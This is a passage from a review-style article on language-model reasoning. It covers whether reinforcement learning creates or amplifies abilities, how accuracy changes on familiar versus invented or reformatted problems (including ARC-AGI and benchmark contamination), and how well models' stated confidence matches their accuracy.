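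Opening words may explain most of the gain on MATH-500 but only a third on the AIME because the AIME problems are harder and leave more places to go wrong after a good start. The models and the limits on answer length also differed, so we can't tell from these two experiments which factor is responsible.

### Selecting a method and improving it

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled the methods a model had learned as well as its skills. Their problems use arithmetic that wraps around at 11, like an 11-hour clock, with made-up symbols in place of the numbers. For example, a problem might start at 5, add 9 and multiply by 2. The sum, 14, wraps to 3, and doubling gives 6. In an evaluation problem, the model is given the start and must find the result, and in an inversion problem it is given the result and must find the start.

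They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on solutions to problems with 2 to 5 steps. Some copies were trained only on forward reasoning, which applies the steps in order and suits evaluation. Others were trained only on backward reasoning, which undoes the steps from the end and suits inversion. A third group was trained on both, with the direction chosen at random for each problem. The table shows accuracy on problems with 6 to 9 steps, before and after reinforcement learning on short or long problems.

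| Method in the fine-tuning examples | Before | After practice on 2–5 steps | After practice on 6–9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% |
| Forward only | 57.0% | 48.0% | 58.3% |
| Both | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

Within about 40 training steps, the models that had seen both methods learned to use forward reasoning for evaluation and backward reasoning for inversion. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call this strategy selection, and it produced most of the gain. Strategy improvement, in which the model gets better at a method it already has, was slower and needed harder practice problems. The backward-only models went from 38.9% to 96.0% on long inversion problems after practising on long problems, but got worse after practising on short ones.

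No model invented the method it hadn't seen. The forward-only models stayed at about 11% on long inversion problems, and the backward-only models at about 12% on long evaluation problems, close to the 9% expected from guessing among 11 symbols. Some attempts earned a reward by luck, but rewarding lucky guesses teaches nothing useful. Pass@k would be misleading here, because random guessing would solve 95% of such problems within 32 attempts.

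Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tried combined problems, in which the answer to one part feeds into the next. If the fine-tuning examples included two-part problems, reinforcement learning extended the skill to problems with three to five parts. Without those examples, reinforcement learning produced no improvement, although the model could already solve each part. The researchers say this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

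### Three starting points

Qu argues that the question of whether reinforcement learning creates abilities has no general answer, because it depends on what the model can do beforehand. Two measurements matter. One is whether the model ever produces a complete correct solution within a realistic number of attempts. The other is whether it can carry out each separate step when someone tells it which step to do. They give three regimes:

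- In the amplification regime, the model has the steps and sometimes produces whole solutions. Reinforcement learning makes those solutions more frequent, so pass@1 rises a lot and pass@k at large $k$ rises little.
- In the composition-limited regime, the model has the steps but rarely or never puts them together. Reinforcement learning can help only if some complete solutions turn up in practice.
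- In the acquisition-limited regime, the model lacks at least one of the steps and needs other training first.

Qu tested this with the functions F and G on three small models. Each problem needed two to four operations, including both functions. Some copies learned only F beforehand, some learned F and G separately, and some also saw 100 or 300 examples of combinations. All then had the same 150 updates of reinforcement learning. These are some of the results on 150 new problems:

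| Model | Taught beforehand | pass@1, before → after | pass@64, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | F and G, 100 combinations | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | F and G, 300 combinations | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B | F and G separately | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 50.0% |

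The model in the second row did every step perfectly but gained nothing from reinforcement learning, because it never produced a complete solution to reward. With 100 examples of combinations, it succeeded occasionally, and reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@64, the latter by 30 points. In contrast, Yue and colleagues' models got worse at large $k$ after reinforcement learning.

Gemma, a small model from Google, looks like an exception because it improved even though it had scored 0% on the new problems with 64 attempts at each. Qu found in the records that, before training, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 practice problems at least once in 64 attempts. That could be as few as 6 successes in 128,000 attempts. At that rate, we would expect less than one success in the 9,600 attempts on the new problems, so a score of 0% was unsurprising. A few rare successes in practice may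 have been enough to start the improvement.

This account fits most of the findings. Reinforcement learning clearly amplified an existing ability on the 29 GSM8K problems, which the base model already solved in nearly a quarter of attempts, and on most of the problems in Yue and colleagues' tests. Yuan and colleagues' models started with all the steps but not the ability to combine them. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' forward-only models had no method for inversion, and practice didn't give them one. Reinforcement learning can therefore both amplify existing abilities and create new ones, even in the same training run, as the easy and hard chess puzzles suggest.

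The conflict between the results of Yuan and colleagues and those of Krishnamurthy and colleagues is only partly resolved. The results would be compatible if Yuan's model occasionally produced complete combinations at the start of practice and Krishnamurthy's almost never did. Checking this would require measuring both models' success rates in the same way before training, excluding guesses.

Qu's scheme also has problems. Some copies that learned F alone and then saw 300 combinations used G correctly inside longer solutions but scored about 0% when asked to do G by itself, so testing the steps separately can miss a skill that the model has in context. Qu accepts that the results don't yet show that measuring the separate steps predicts anything that the success rate on whole problems doesn't. The scheme also has no principled threshold between the regimes. If a researcher can assign a model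 to a regime only after seeing how training turned out, the scheme can explain the results but can't predict them.

Qu also cites Bansal and colleagues (2026), whose results suggest that the order of training matters. Reinforcement learning could improve performance at large $k$ as well as pass@1 when they applied it directly to versions of a model saved during pre-training, but it tended to sharpen the model's output when supervised fine-tuning came first. If a study finds no gain at large $k$, the whole training recipe may therefore be responsible, not reinforcement learning alone.

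### From small models to frontier systems

The models in these experiments are much smaller than frontier systems, and most of the training runs are short. The chess models have at most 1 billion weights, the models in Qu's and Krishnamurthy and colleagues' experiments have 1 to 2 billion, and the largest in Yue and colleagues' comparison has 32 billion. Qu used 150 updates, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues used 500 to 1,000 steps. The length of training matters because short runs can be misleading. Du and colleagues' lenient score hardly moved in the short run, which on its own would have suggested that practice mostly changes the format, but it rose by 11 points in the longer run.

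Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new methods emerge, but they point to ProRL, a 2025 study of prolonged training, as a sign that new abilities may come from continued practice on hard problems. The chess results also suggest that short runs with little computing understate the role of reinforcement learning. For the 20-million-weight model, the best share of computing to use for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total computing grew. Because that trend comes from small chess models, it is a reason for caution about the small experiments, but it can't be used to estimate the best share for frontier models.

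The controlled experiments could also lead to the opposite error, because they use tasks with a handful of known steps and a perfect checker. A model might easily learn to combine F and G through reinforcement learning and still fail to find the right lemma for an unfamiliar theorem, where nobody can list the steps in advance.

Outsiders can't repeat the comparison on frontier systems, because the companies that build them generally don't release the base versions. Pass@k also takes a lot of compute for long tasks. If one attempt at a software project takes a million tokens, 256 attempts take 256 million tokens for a single problem. Yue and colleagues mention that practice over many rounds of interaction with an environment might produce new abilities, but their test needs the most compute for this kind of task.

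For long tasks, it is harder to tell whether reinforcement learning has amplified an ability or created one. Suppose a task needs 50 correct decisions in a row and a base model makes each one correctly 80% of the time. It would finish about once in 70,000 attempts, and its pass@256 would be 0.4%. If reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of each decision to 99%, the model would finish 60% of the time. This would look like amplification if we measured single decisions, but like a new ability if we measured the whole task, even with 256 attempts allowed.

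## Testing the same skill on familiar and unfamiliar material

A tester without access to a model's base version or training data can still change the questions. The new questions should require the same reasoning but use material that is less likely to have appeared in training, and the tester measures how far accuracy drops. If model A got its 70 right answers by recalling near-copies, it should do much worse on the changed questions, while model B should do about as well as before.

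### Four ways to change a problem

| Change | Original problem | Changed problem |
|---|---|---|
| New numbers, new answer | Anna has 3 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 7. How many are left? (29) | Anna has 4 boxes of 15 pencils and gives away 8. How many are left? (52) |
| New wording, same answer | As above (29) | Anna started with three boxes of a dozen pencils, but a friend took seven. How many does she still have? (29) |
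| Invented facts | A passage dates Apollo 11 to 1969 and Apollo 17 to 1972. How many years lie between them? (3) | A passage dates Dravik 2 to 1958 and Dravik 5 to 1963. How many years lie between them? (5) |
| Rare notation | Anna's pencils (29) | The same problem in base 7: 3 boxes of 15, and she gives away 10 (41) |

If the numbers change, a model that has stored only the answer 29 will get the problem wrong, but one that has stored the method of multiplying and then subtracting can still solve it. New wording is a weaker test of memory, because a model that recognises the problem can still give the stored answer. It mainly detects models that depend on exact phrasing. Invented facts make knowledge of the real world useless, so the model has to work from the passage. Rare notation keeps the method the same but adds a translation step, which a model can get wrong even if it knows the method.

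*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu et al., 2024) used this approach with counterfactual tasks, which are familiar tasks with one rule changed. One task was to write Python code as if the first item in a list had position 1 instead of 0. Many models ignored the instruction and wrote ordinary Python, according to *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (Han, Pari et al., 2025). *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2025) turned 100 school word problems into templates and filled in different names and numbers to make new versions. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, but later researchers have kept the designs.

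### Real and invented documents

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, applied the template method to longer texts. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, such as the Apollo programme, and wrote 12 questions about each. Then they made ten fictitious versions of each text, with new names, dates and numbers. This gave them 12,000 questions about fictitious texts to compare with 1,200 about real ones.

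The new documents had to stay coherent. If 14 casualties in the original consist of 9 injured and 5 dead, the replacement numbers must also add up. Events must keep their order, and nobody can live to 800. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, drafted the templates and questions, and 15 people checked them and changed almost half of the question-answer pairs. An earlier benchmark, CofCa, had compared real and fictional texts using different questions for each, and Tighidet and colleagues argue that the difference between the questions could explain its whole result. They therefore compare each question only with its own invented versions:

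$$\Delta_i = \bar{Y}_i^{\text{fictitious}} - Y_i^{\text{factual}}$$

Here $Y_i^{\text{factual}}$ is 1 if the model answers question $i$ correctly on the real document and 0 otherwise, and $\bar{Y}_i^{\text{fictitious}}$ is the same score averaged over the ten invented versions. A negative $\Delta_i$ means the model did worse on the invented versions.

They tested nine models. These are five of them, with accuracy over all the questions:

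| Model | Real documents | Invented documents | Change in number of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7% | 92.3% | × 1.78 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 93.7% | 90.3% | × 1.53 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 91.8% | 88.8% | × 1.36 |
| Olmo-3 7B Think | 80.9% | 75.6% | × 1.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 78.3% | 76.9% | × 1.06 |

The drops are larger on questions that need some reasoning and whose answers change with the document. All nine models did worse on the invented versions of these questions, by 6.5 to 8.1 points, and every drop was statistically significant. The biggest single drop, 15.7 points, was for a small model on questions that need inference but are not mainly about arithmetic or dates. When the answer stayed the same despite the new names and numbers, the results ranged from a 6-point drop to a small gain, and only three models had a significant drop.

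The models therefore keep most of their accuracy on the invented documents, so they cannot simply be reciting what they knew about Apollo. But familiarity still helps, and a small drop in accuracy can mean a large proportional increase in errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate of the nine models, made nearly twice as many mistakes on the invented documents as on the familiar ones.

Tighidet and colleagues also checked whether models that failed on an invented document had given the real-world answer instead. Only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers to reasoning questions matched it, so they conclude that copying from memory is not the main cause of failure. But an invented document contains no famous names to trigger a memory, and the check doesn't cover answers about the real document, where a model that remembered the answer and a model that worked it out would both be right.

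Documents with only some of the names and numbers replaced give better evidence that stored knowledge interferes. Accuracy fell as the replaced share rose towards half, then partly recovered when everything was invented. A document that puts a real astronaut on a mission that never happened contradicts what the model has learned, while a fully invented document contradicts much less of it.

Something other than lost knowledge could also cause the drop. An invented name usually splits into more tokens than a famous one, which might make it harder for the model to follow through a long passage.

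### Known algorithms in obscure programming languages

Han and colleagues tested a more drastic change of notation. They asked models to write programs in Brainf\*\*k and Befunge for tasks that they describe as easy for models in Python, such as sorting a list. Hobbyists designed both languages to be strange, but they are real languages that can express any algorithm Python can. Brainf\*\*k has only eight commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change, read or print their contents. To print the letter K, a program has to raise a cell to 75, the number that stands for K, and then print it. A Befunge program is a two-dimensional grid that the computer can follow in any direction.

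The prompts included the full rules of the language and examples with explanations, so the models did not need to know either language beforehand. The printing tasks came with ten examples. The table shows accuracy for three of the six models, all from 2024.

| Task | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainf\*\*k: print a two-letter word | 10% | 13% | 65% |
| Brainf\*\*k: copy five characters | 0% | 0% | 95% |
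| Brainf\*\*k: sort five items | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Befunge: print a two-letter word | 93% | 100% | 93% |
| Befunge: first Fibonacci numbers | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Befunge: factorial | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Sorting is a poor test of whether a model can transfer a known algorithm, because it is much harder in Brainf\*\*k than in Python. Brainf\*\*k has no command for comparing two numbers, so the programmer has to build the comparison from commands that add or subtract one. Even a person who can sort in Python might fail to do it in Brainf\*\*k.

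Copying five characters is a fairer test. A program can do this by repeating two commands five times, one to read a character and one to print it. GPT-4o and Llama scored 0% even though they were given the rules. o1, an OpenAI model trained with a lot of reinforcement learning, scored 95%.

Han and colleagues think reinforcement learning probably explains o1's lead. But o1 also writes a long chain of thought before answering, which the other models were not trained to do, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of practice from the effect of writing out the reasoning. o1 had no advantage in Befunge. Because of the failures on the harder tasks, Han and colleagues proposed using rewards to teach a model to reason before it learns much text. Those failures are two years old, so we can't tell from them how current models would do.

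### Tracing wrong tokens to the training text

A drop in accuracy shows that familiarity matters, but not where in a solution it matters. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to find this out in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*. They used OLMo 2 13B Instruct because the Allen Institute for AI has published its pre-training data, so anyone can count how often a phrase occurs there.

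They first made rarer versions of four kinds of task. In school word problems from GSM8K, for example, they multiplied each number by one prime and added another, so that 10 might become 13 × 10 + 17 = 147. In other versions they divided the numbers by 100 or wrote them in base 2. The rarer counting problems used less common fruits and longer lists. The book-title task normally asks for a title in standard capitalization, and the rare version asks for an unusual capitalization style that depends on the last word.

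| Task | Chain of thought: usual | Chain of thought: rare | Direct answer: usual | Direct answer: rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | 82.0% | 25.6% | – | – |
| Calculating a formula | 89.8% | 39.3% | 33.3% | 11.3% |
| Counting | 43.1% | 19.2% | 40.5% | 21.4% |
| Capitalising book titles | 26.7% | 53.1% | 87.5% | 47.8% |

They then scored individual tokens of the chain of thought. For a token that the model has written, they take the 20 candidates that the model considered most probable at that point, $x_1$ to $x_{20}$, and the words just before it, $w$. The local memorisation score is

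$$\text{score}_{\text{local}} = \rho\left(\{P(x_i)\},\ \{f(w, x_i)\}\right)$$

where $P(x_i)$ is the model's probability for candidate $x_i$, $f(w, x_i)$ is how often it follows $w$ in the pre-training data, and $\rho$ is the rank correlation, which is 1 if the two lists put the candidates in the same order. Two similar scores measure how often the candidates occur together with important words in the question, or with words earlier in the answer.

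In one example, the model had to count how often "pitanga", a fruit, appeared in a list, and it wrongly answered 5. The local score was 0.81 because "appearing 5" is a common phrase in the training data. The score for words in the question was 0.03.

Among tokens that GPT-4o marked as wrong, the local score was the highest of the three in 44% to 67% of cases, depending on the task. This does not mean that memory caused that share of the mistakes, because one of the three scores is always the highest, even when all three are low. A language model's probabilities should also often resemble the frequencies in its training text, whether or not it is about to make a mistake.

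In faulty steps, the token with the highest memorisation score was wrong about 31% of the time, compared with about 14% for a randomly chosen token. Correct steps had higher memorisation scores than incorrect ones on the usual problems, but lower scores on the rare problems. Continuing with a common phrase therefore seems to help the model on usual problems and mislead it on rare ones.

### Puzzles nobody has seen

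The studies above change familiar tasks, while Chollet's ARC-AGI, based on his definition of intelligence as efficient learning, uses tasks that are meant to be new to everyone. The first version, from 2019, contains puzzles with coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 squares. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, and the official scores come from puzzles that the organisers keep private. The second version, from 2025, has the same format but harder rules.

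Language models without a chain of thought did badly on these puzzles, and reasoning models such as o1 and o3 were the first to make real progress. The organisers now doubt how much of the later progress came from reasoning. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the puzzles as grids of integers, and the prompt did not mention ARC-AGI or colours. Its reasoning still referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the correct colours for those integers in ARC-AGI.

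The model had therefore recognised the format. Hundreds of the puzzles have been public since 2019, so this doesn't show that the model had seen any of the private ones. But a developer can raise scores on the private puzzles without seeing them. A program can generate new puzzles of the same type, a model can attempt them, and the developer can train the model on the successful attempts. After millions of attempts, a private puzzle may closely resemble one the model has practised. Chollet and colleagues believe that something like this has happened on both versions, by accident or by design, though they can't measure how much it raised the scores.

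### Games without instructions

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games, of which only 25 are public. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a square. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what the keys do and what counts as winning. The designers avoided numbers, letters, familiar pictures and similarities to existing games.

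A player's score depends on how many actions it needs. If a typical successful person finishes a level in $h$ actions and the model takes $a$, the model earns

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap on the credit for beating the person. A model that takes twice as many actions earns 25%, and one that takes ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels count for more, and levels that the model does not finish earn nothing.

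Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished it on their first encounter. When the foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, it means that someone solved each game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average person scores much lower, at 48% on the public games.

The best model at the release in March 2026 was Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50% according to the April revision of the foundation's paper. The first level of a five-level game is worth a fifteenth of the score. A model would therefore get 0.50% if it finished the first level as efficiently as a person in about 4 of the 55 games used for this test and achieved nothing else.

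ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that some early failures happened because both models kept mistaking new games for ones they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger or Sokoban, and then choosing actions that suited the known game.

In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, scored 62.7% on the same private set. With a different harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's actions back, it scored 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both figures at several settings for how long the model reasons:

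| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two harnesses differ in what the model can remember. With the standard one, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. According to OpenAI's July post, this harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. The provider's harness keeps the reasoning and summarises older material instead of deleting it. When OpenAI made the same changes for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

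The harness explains why one model can have two such different scores, but it can't explain the rise from 0.50% to 62.7%, because both of those scores come from the foundation's standard test. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores came from different harnesses, and acknowledges that TNW had made the same comparison. On the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large rise.

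ARC Prize and OpenAI reasonably disagree about which harness is fairer. ARC Prize argues that a generally intelligent system should be able to decide for itself what to write down, and that using one simple harness allows a fair comparison between companies. OpenAI replies that the simple harness makes the model work out the game again at every move, which is not how its products operate. The provider's harness contains no advice about the games, and it is closer to the conditions of the human baseline in one respect, since the people who set that baseline could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier.

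Advice about the games can help a model greatly on one game without helping it on others. In a test before the release, a harness that researchers built around a few public games raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The foundation therefore excludes such harnesses from its official ranking.

Greater reasoning capacity plausibly explains most of the rise. The private games have different mechanics from the public ones, and a stored solution to one game is little use in another. With the provider's harness and the maximum setting, Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96% of levels. It also wrote compact notes on each game's rules in a notation it invented as it went, which looks like working something out on the spot.

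But practice could produce some of the same behaviour. By September, the format and 25 sample games had been available to developers for about six months. They could have generated thousands of similar games and rewarded the model for exploring them efficiently, which *ARC-AGI-3* itself warns about. A model trained like this would learn to test each key, look for a goal and keep good notes. Those skills are useful, but they might help much less outside small grid games with fixed rules. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of this practice Astra had. General ability could also have really improved in six months, and the scores alone can't separate that from the effect of practice.

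ARC Prize considers Astra's result meaningful progress in generalisation but does not claim that it shows general intelligence. The most useful next test would use a format that developers first see after they finish training the model.

### Test questions in the training data

Sometimes there is direct evidence that a model has seen the test. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks from the SWE-bench coding test. In each task, a model has to fix a fault in existing software, and automatic tests check the repair. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the set, which is described on Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) and in a report in The Decoder. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that reject correct solutions.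 OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer useful for measuring coding ability.

Exposure raises a model's score, and faulty tests lower it. The two faults may also interact, because a test that rejects correct repairs may still accept the original programmer's repair, which a model that has seen it can reproduce. Success on such a problem would be better evidence of memory than of skill. The audit shows that exposure happened, but not how many points it added to any model's score.

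### Harder problems, closed data and recall

Changing a problem can make it harder as well as less familiar. Li and colleagues' base-2 versions turn 300 into 100101100, and a slip in any of the nine digits ruins the answer. Some of the drop from 82.0% to 25.6% on word problems must come from this. Subtracting the drop of a comparison group that finds both versions equally familiar would correct for it:

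$$\text{effect of familiarity} = (a_{\text{usual}} - a_{\text{rare}}) - (b_{\text{usual}} - b_{\text{rare}})$$

Here $a$ is the model's accuracy and $b$ is the group's. If a group of people fell from 80% to 50% on the same problems, 30 of the model's 56 points would come from difficulty and about 26 from familiarity. The group should be equally practised with both kinds of problem, which is hard to arrange because people have also had more practice with ordinary numbers than with base 2.

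Scores on translated problems can also differ for several reasons. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, gave three models the same 250 school-level problems in 11 languages, cut the models' chains of thought short at various points and made them answer at once. Averaged over the cut-off points, the largest model scored 0.75 in English and 0.38 in Swahili. The mathematics is identical, but the model may have seen the English problems before, understand Swahili less well, or have had less practice reasoning in it.

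Researchers also rarely know which material is unfamiliar to a model. Li and colleagues could count phrases in OLMo's training data because those data are public. The only other suitable family they knew of was Pythia, which gets under 5% of GSM8K problems right. For most models, testers have to guess that an invented name or an obscure language is rare in the training data. Even a correct guess can become wrong, because developers can train on a test once it is public. MemoReason partly avoids this problem because its templates can produce new documents.

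A drop in accuracy also can't be divided neatly into a share for memory and a share for reasoning. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on four-digit additions, 5% of which had wrong answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. The models first learned to add, and at that stage they gave the correct sum even for the corrupted examples (5485 in this case). Later they memorised the wrong answers, but they could still add new numbers almost perfectly. They also still computed the correct sum internally before producing the memorised one. So a model that recalls the answer to a familiar question can still be able to work out the answer to an unfamiliar one.

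A chain of thought complicates this further, because it can help a model remember as well as reason. Writing down the right name or formula may lead the model to recall a fact that it would not have recalled from the question alone.

Tighidet and colleagues' results fit the possibility that written steps help with more than reasoning. They compared two versions of Olmo-3 7B, one trained to write a chain of thought and one not. The version trained to write a chain of thought scored 15.0 points higher on reasoning questions about real documents, but only 12.6 points higher on questions about invented ones. If the written steps helped only with reasoning, we would expect about the same gain on both. But the 2.4-point difference is small, and the two versions also differ in other parts of their training. In GPT-OSS 20B, the gap between real and invented documents was 3.1 points at low reasoning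 effort and 4.4 at high effort, but the change was not statistically significant.

Liu and colleagues' test shows that a model's answer doesn't always come from its written steps. In English, French and Chinese, the largest model got about 20% of the school-level problems right without writing any steps. It might have worked these out inside the network or remembered them, and they found some signs of memorisation. On the much harder AIME problems, this success without written steps largely disappeared.

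Writing out steps can also interfere with recall. OLMo 2 capitalised ordinary book titles correctly 87.5% of the time when it answered directly, but 26.7% with a chain of thought. It had probably memorised many of the titles, and spelling out the rules word by word gave it more chances to make mistakes. On the unusual capitalisation, which it couldn't have learned from book covers, the chain of thought raised its accuracy from 47.8% to 53.1%.

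## Measuring stated and token-probability confidence against accuracy

A model that does worse on unfamiliar questions could still be safe to rely on if its confidence fell as much as its accuracy. To test whether this happens, researchers ask many models the same questions, record their confidence in each answer, and compare it with their accuracy.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, compared confidence with accuracy in 11 models from 2024 and 2025. They published their plan beforehand, which made it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards. They class five models as reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, because companies market them that way, and the other six as chat models, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1. On most questions, the model wrote brief reasoning, chose an answer and stated the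 probability that the answer was right. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and got 79% of the answers right.

The gap varied a lot between the six sets of questions. The table averages the results of the 11 models on each set.

| Question set | Task | Stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science trivia | 91% | 96% |
| SAT-EN | Questions on a reading passage | 82% | 94% |
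| BoolQ | True-or-false general knowledge | 92% | 82% |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from a law-school admission test | 84% | 59% |
| LifeEval | Guessing a person's age at death | 61% | 53% |
| HaluEval | Judging an answer that the researchers supply | 69% | 52% |

Weighting these rows by the number of questions lowers average confidence from 88% to 81% and average accuracy from 79% to 72%, so the gap stays at nine points. The models were overconfident on four of the sets and underconfident on the other two.

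The average for the logic puzzles combines two very different groups of models. DeepSeek-R1, o3 and two Gemini models solved 95% to 97% of the puzzles, while the other seven solved 29% to 45%. GPT-4o solved 36% but stated 86% confidence. The results cover only 86 of the original 230 puzzles because Michael and colleagues dropped any question on which even one model gave an unreadable response. If models most often fail to finish the hardest puzzles, the remaining ones are easier than the full set.

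HaluEval measures how well a model checks answers, not how well it answers questions. The prompt shows the model an answer, presents it as the model's own earlier response, and asks how likely it is to be right. About half of the answers are deliberately false. Across all the answers, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 96% confidence and o3 averaged 54%, close to the 52% that were right.

### Guessing a stranger's age at death

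With ordinary questions, a researcher sees only whether an answer was right, not how likely it was to be right. Michael and colleagues built LifeEval so that they could calculate the true probability. A question gives an American's sex and an age that the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The US Social Security Administration publishes tables of the chance of dying at each age, and these give the correct probability:

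$$p = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\,q_i \qquad S_i = \prod_{j=a}^{i-1}(1-q_j)$$

Here $a$ is the age already reached, $k$ is the model's guess and $r$ is the number of years allowed on either side of the guess. $q_i$ is the chance that someone who reaches age $i$ dies at that age, and $S_i$ is the chance of living from $a$ to $i$.

Suppose a man has reached 98, and a model guesses that he will die at 99, with a margin of one year. If the chances of dying at 98, 99 and 100 are 30%, 35% and 40% for people who reach each age, he has a 30% chance of dying at 98, a 0.7 × 35% = 24.5% chance of dying at 99 and a 0.7 × 0.65 × 40% = 18.2% chance of dying at 100. The guess therefore has a 72.7% chance of being within the margin. A model that states 73% confidence is almost exactly right, and one that states 95% is 22 points too high.

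The model's score on the question is this probability, so luck plays no part. Even the best possible guesses would average only 56.8%, because nobody can know when a particular person will die.

| Model | Type | Score | Stated confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.025 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning | 54.5% | 53.1% | 0.040 |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.085 |
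| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.267 |
| Average of five reasoning models | | 54.2% | 53.5% | 0.037 |
| Average of six chat models | | 52.8% | 66.5% | 0.150 |

Reasoning models and chat models are almost equally good at guessing ages, but the chat models' calibration error is four times as large. Haiku 3 scored within two points of GPT-4o but was 20 points more confident. The correlation between stated confidence and true probability averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the others.

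Memory may explain some of the reasoning models' lower ECE. The tables are public, and Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 check every response for signs that the model was using specific figures from them. It found strong signs in 72% of DeepSeek-R1's responses, 71% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 50% of o3's, but in none of GPT-4o's or Haiku 3's. Memory can't explain all of it, because the two Claude reasoning models showed strong signs in under 1% of their responses and still had a lower ECE than any chat model. Among responses with no sign of using the tables, the average ECE was 0.044 for reasoning models and 0.133 for chat models. This comparison is weak because R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 each had 45 or fewer such responses.

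LifeEval is also unusual because the uncertainty is in the world, so a model can work out the right confidence as a statistics problem, without any insight into its own weaknesses. That would favour models that are good at reasoning. On the three sets that mostly test knowledge or reading, the reasoning models had much less of an advantage. Their average ECE was 0.06 on SciQ, 0.14 on SAT-EN and 0.10 on BoolQ, compared with 0.07, 0.16 and 0.12 for the chat models.

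### The hard-easy effect

When the margin was one year, the models stated 34.2% confidence on average, but the true probability was 9.6%. When it was 20 years, they stated 80.5%, but the true probability was 92.0%. People are also overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff described this pattern, called the hard-easy effect, in 1977.

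The simplest explanation is regression to the mean. Confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it moves less than accuracy does when the questions get harder. If $a$ is the true chance of being right, $c$ is the confidence and $m$ is the level at which the two agree, then roughly

$$c = m + b\,(a-m) \qquad\text{and so}\qquad c-a = (1-b)(m-a)$$

where $b$ is how far confidence moves for each point of accuracy. If $b$ is below 1, the model is overconfident whenever $a$ is below $m$ and underconfident whenever $a$ is above it. A straight line through the two LifeEval results gives $b \approx 0.56$ and $m \approx 66\%$. These models would look well calibrated on average if their true chance of success were 66%, and overconfident if someone added harder questions, although nothing about the models had changed. The nine-point average gap therefore depends partly on which questions Michael and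 colleagues chose.

They also measured how much each model's overconfidence rises with difficulty. The measure is close to 0 if confidence fully tracks difficulty and 1 if confidence does not change with difficulty. It averaged 0.17 for the reasoning models and 0.73 for the chat models. Haiku 3 scored 0.996, so its confidence was almost the same for a one-year margin as for a 20-year margin.

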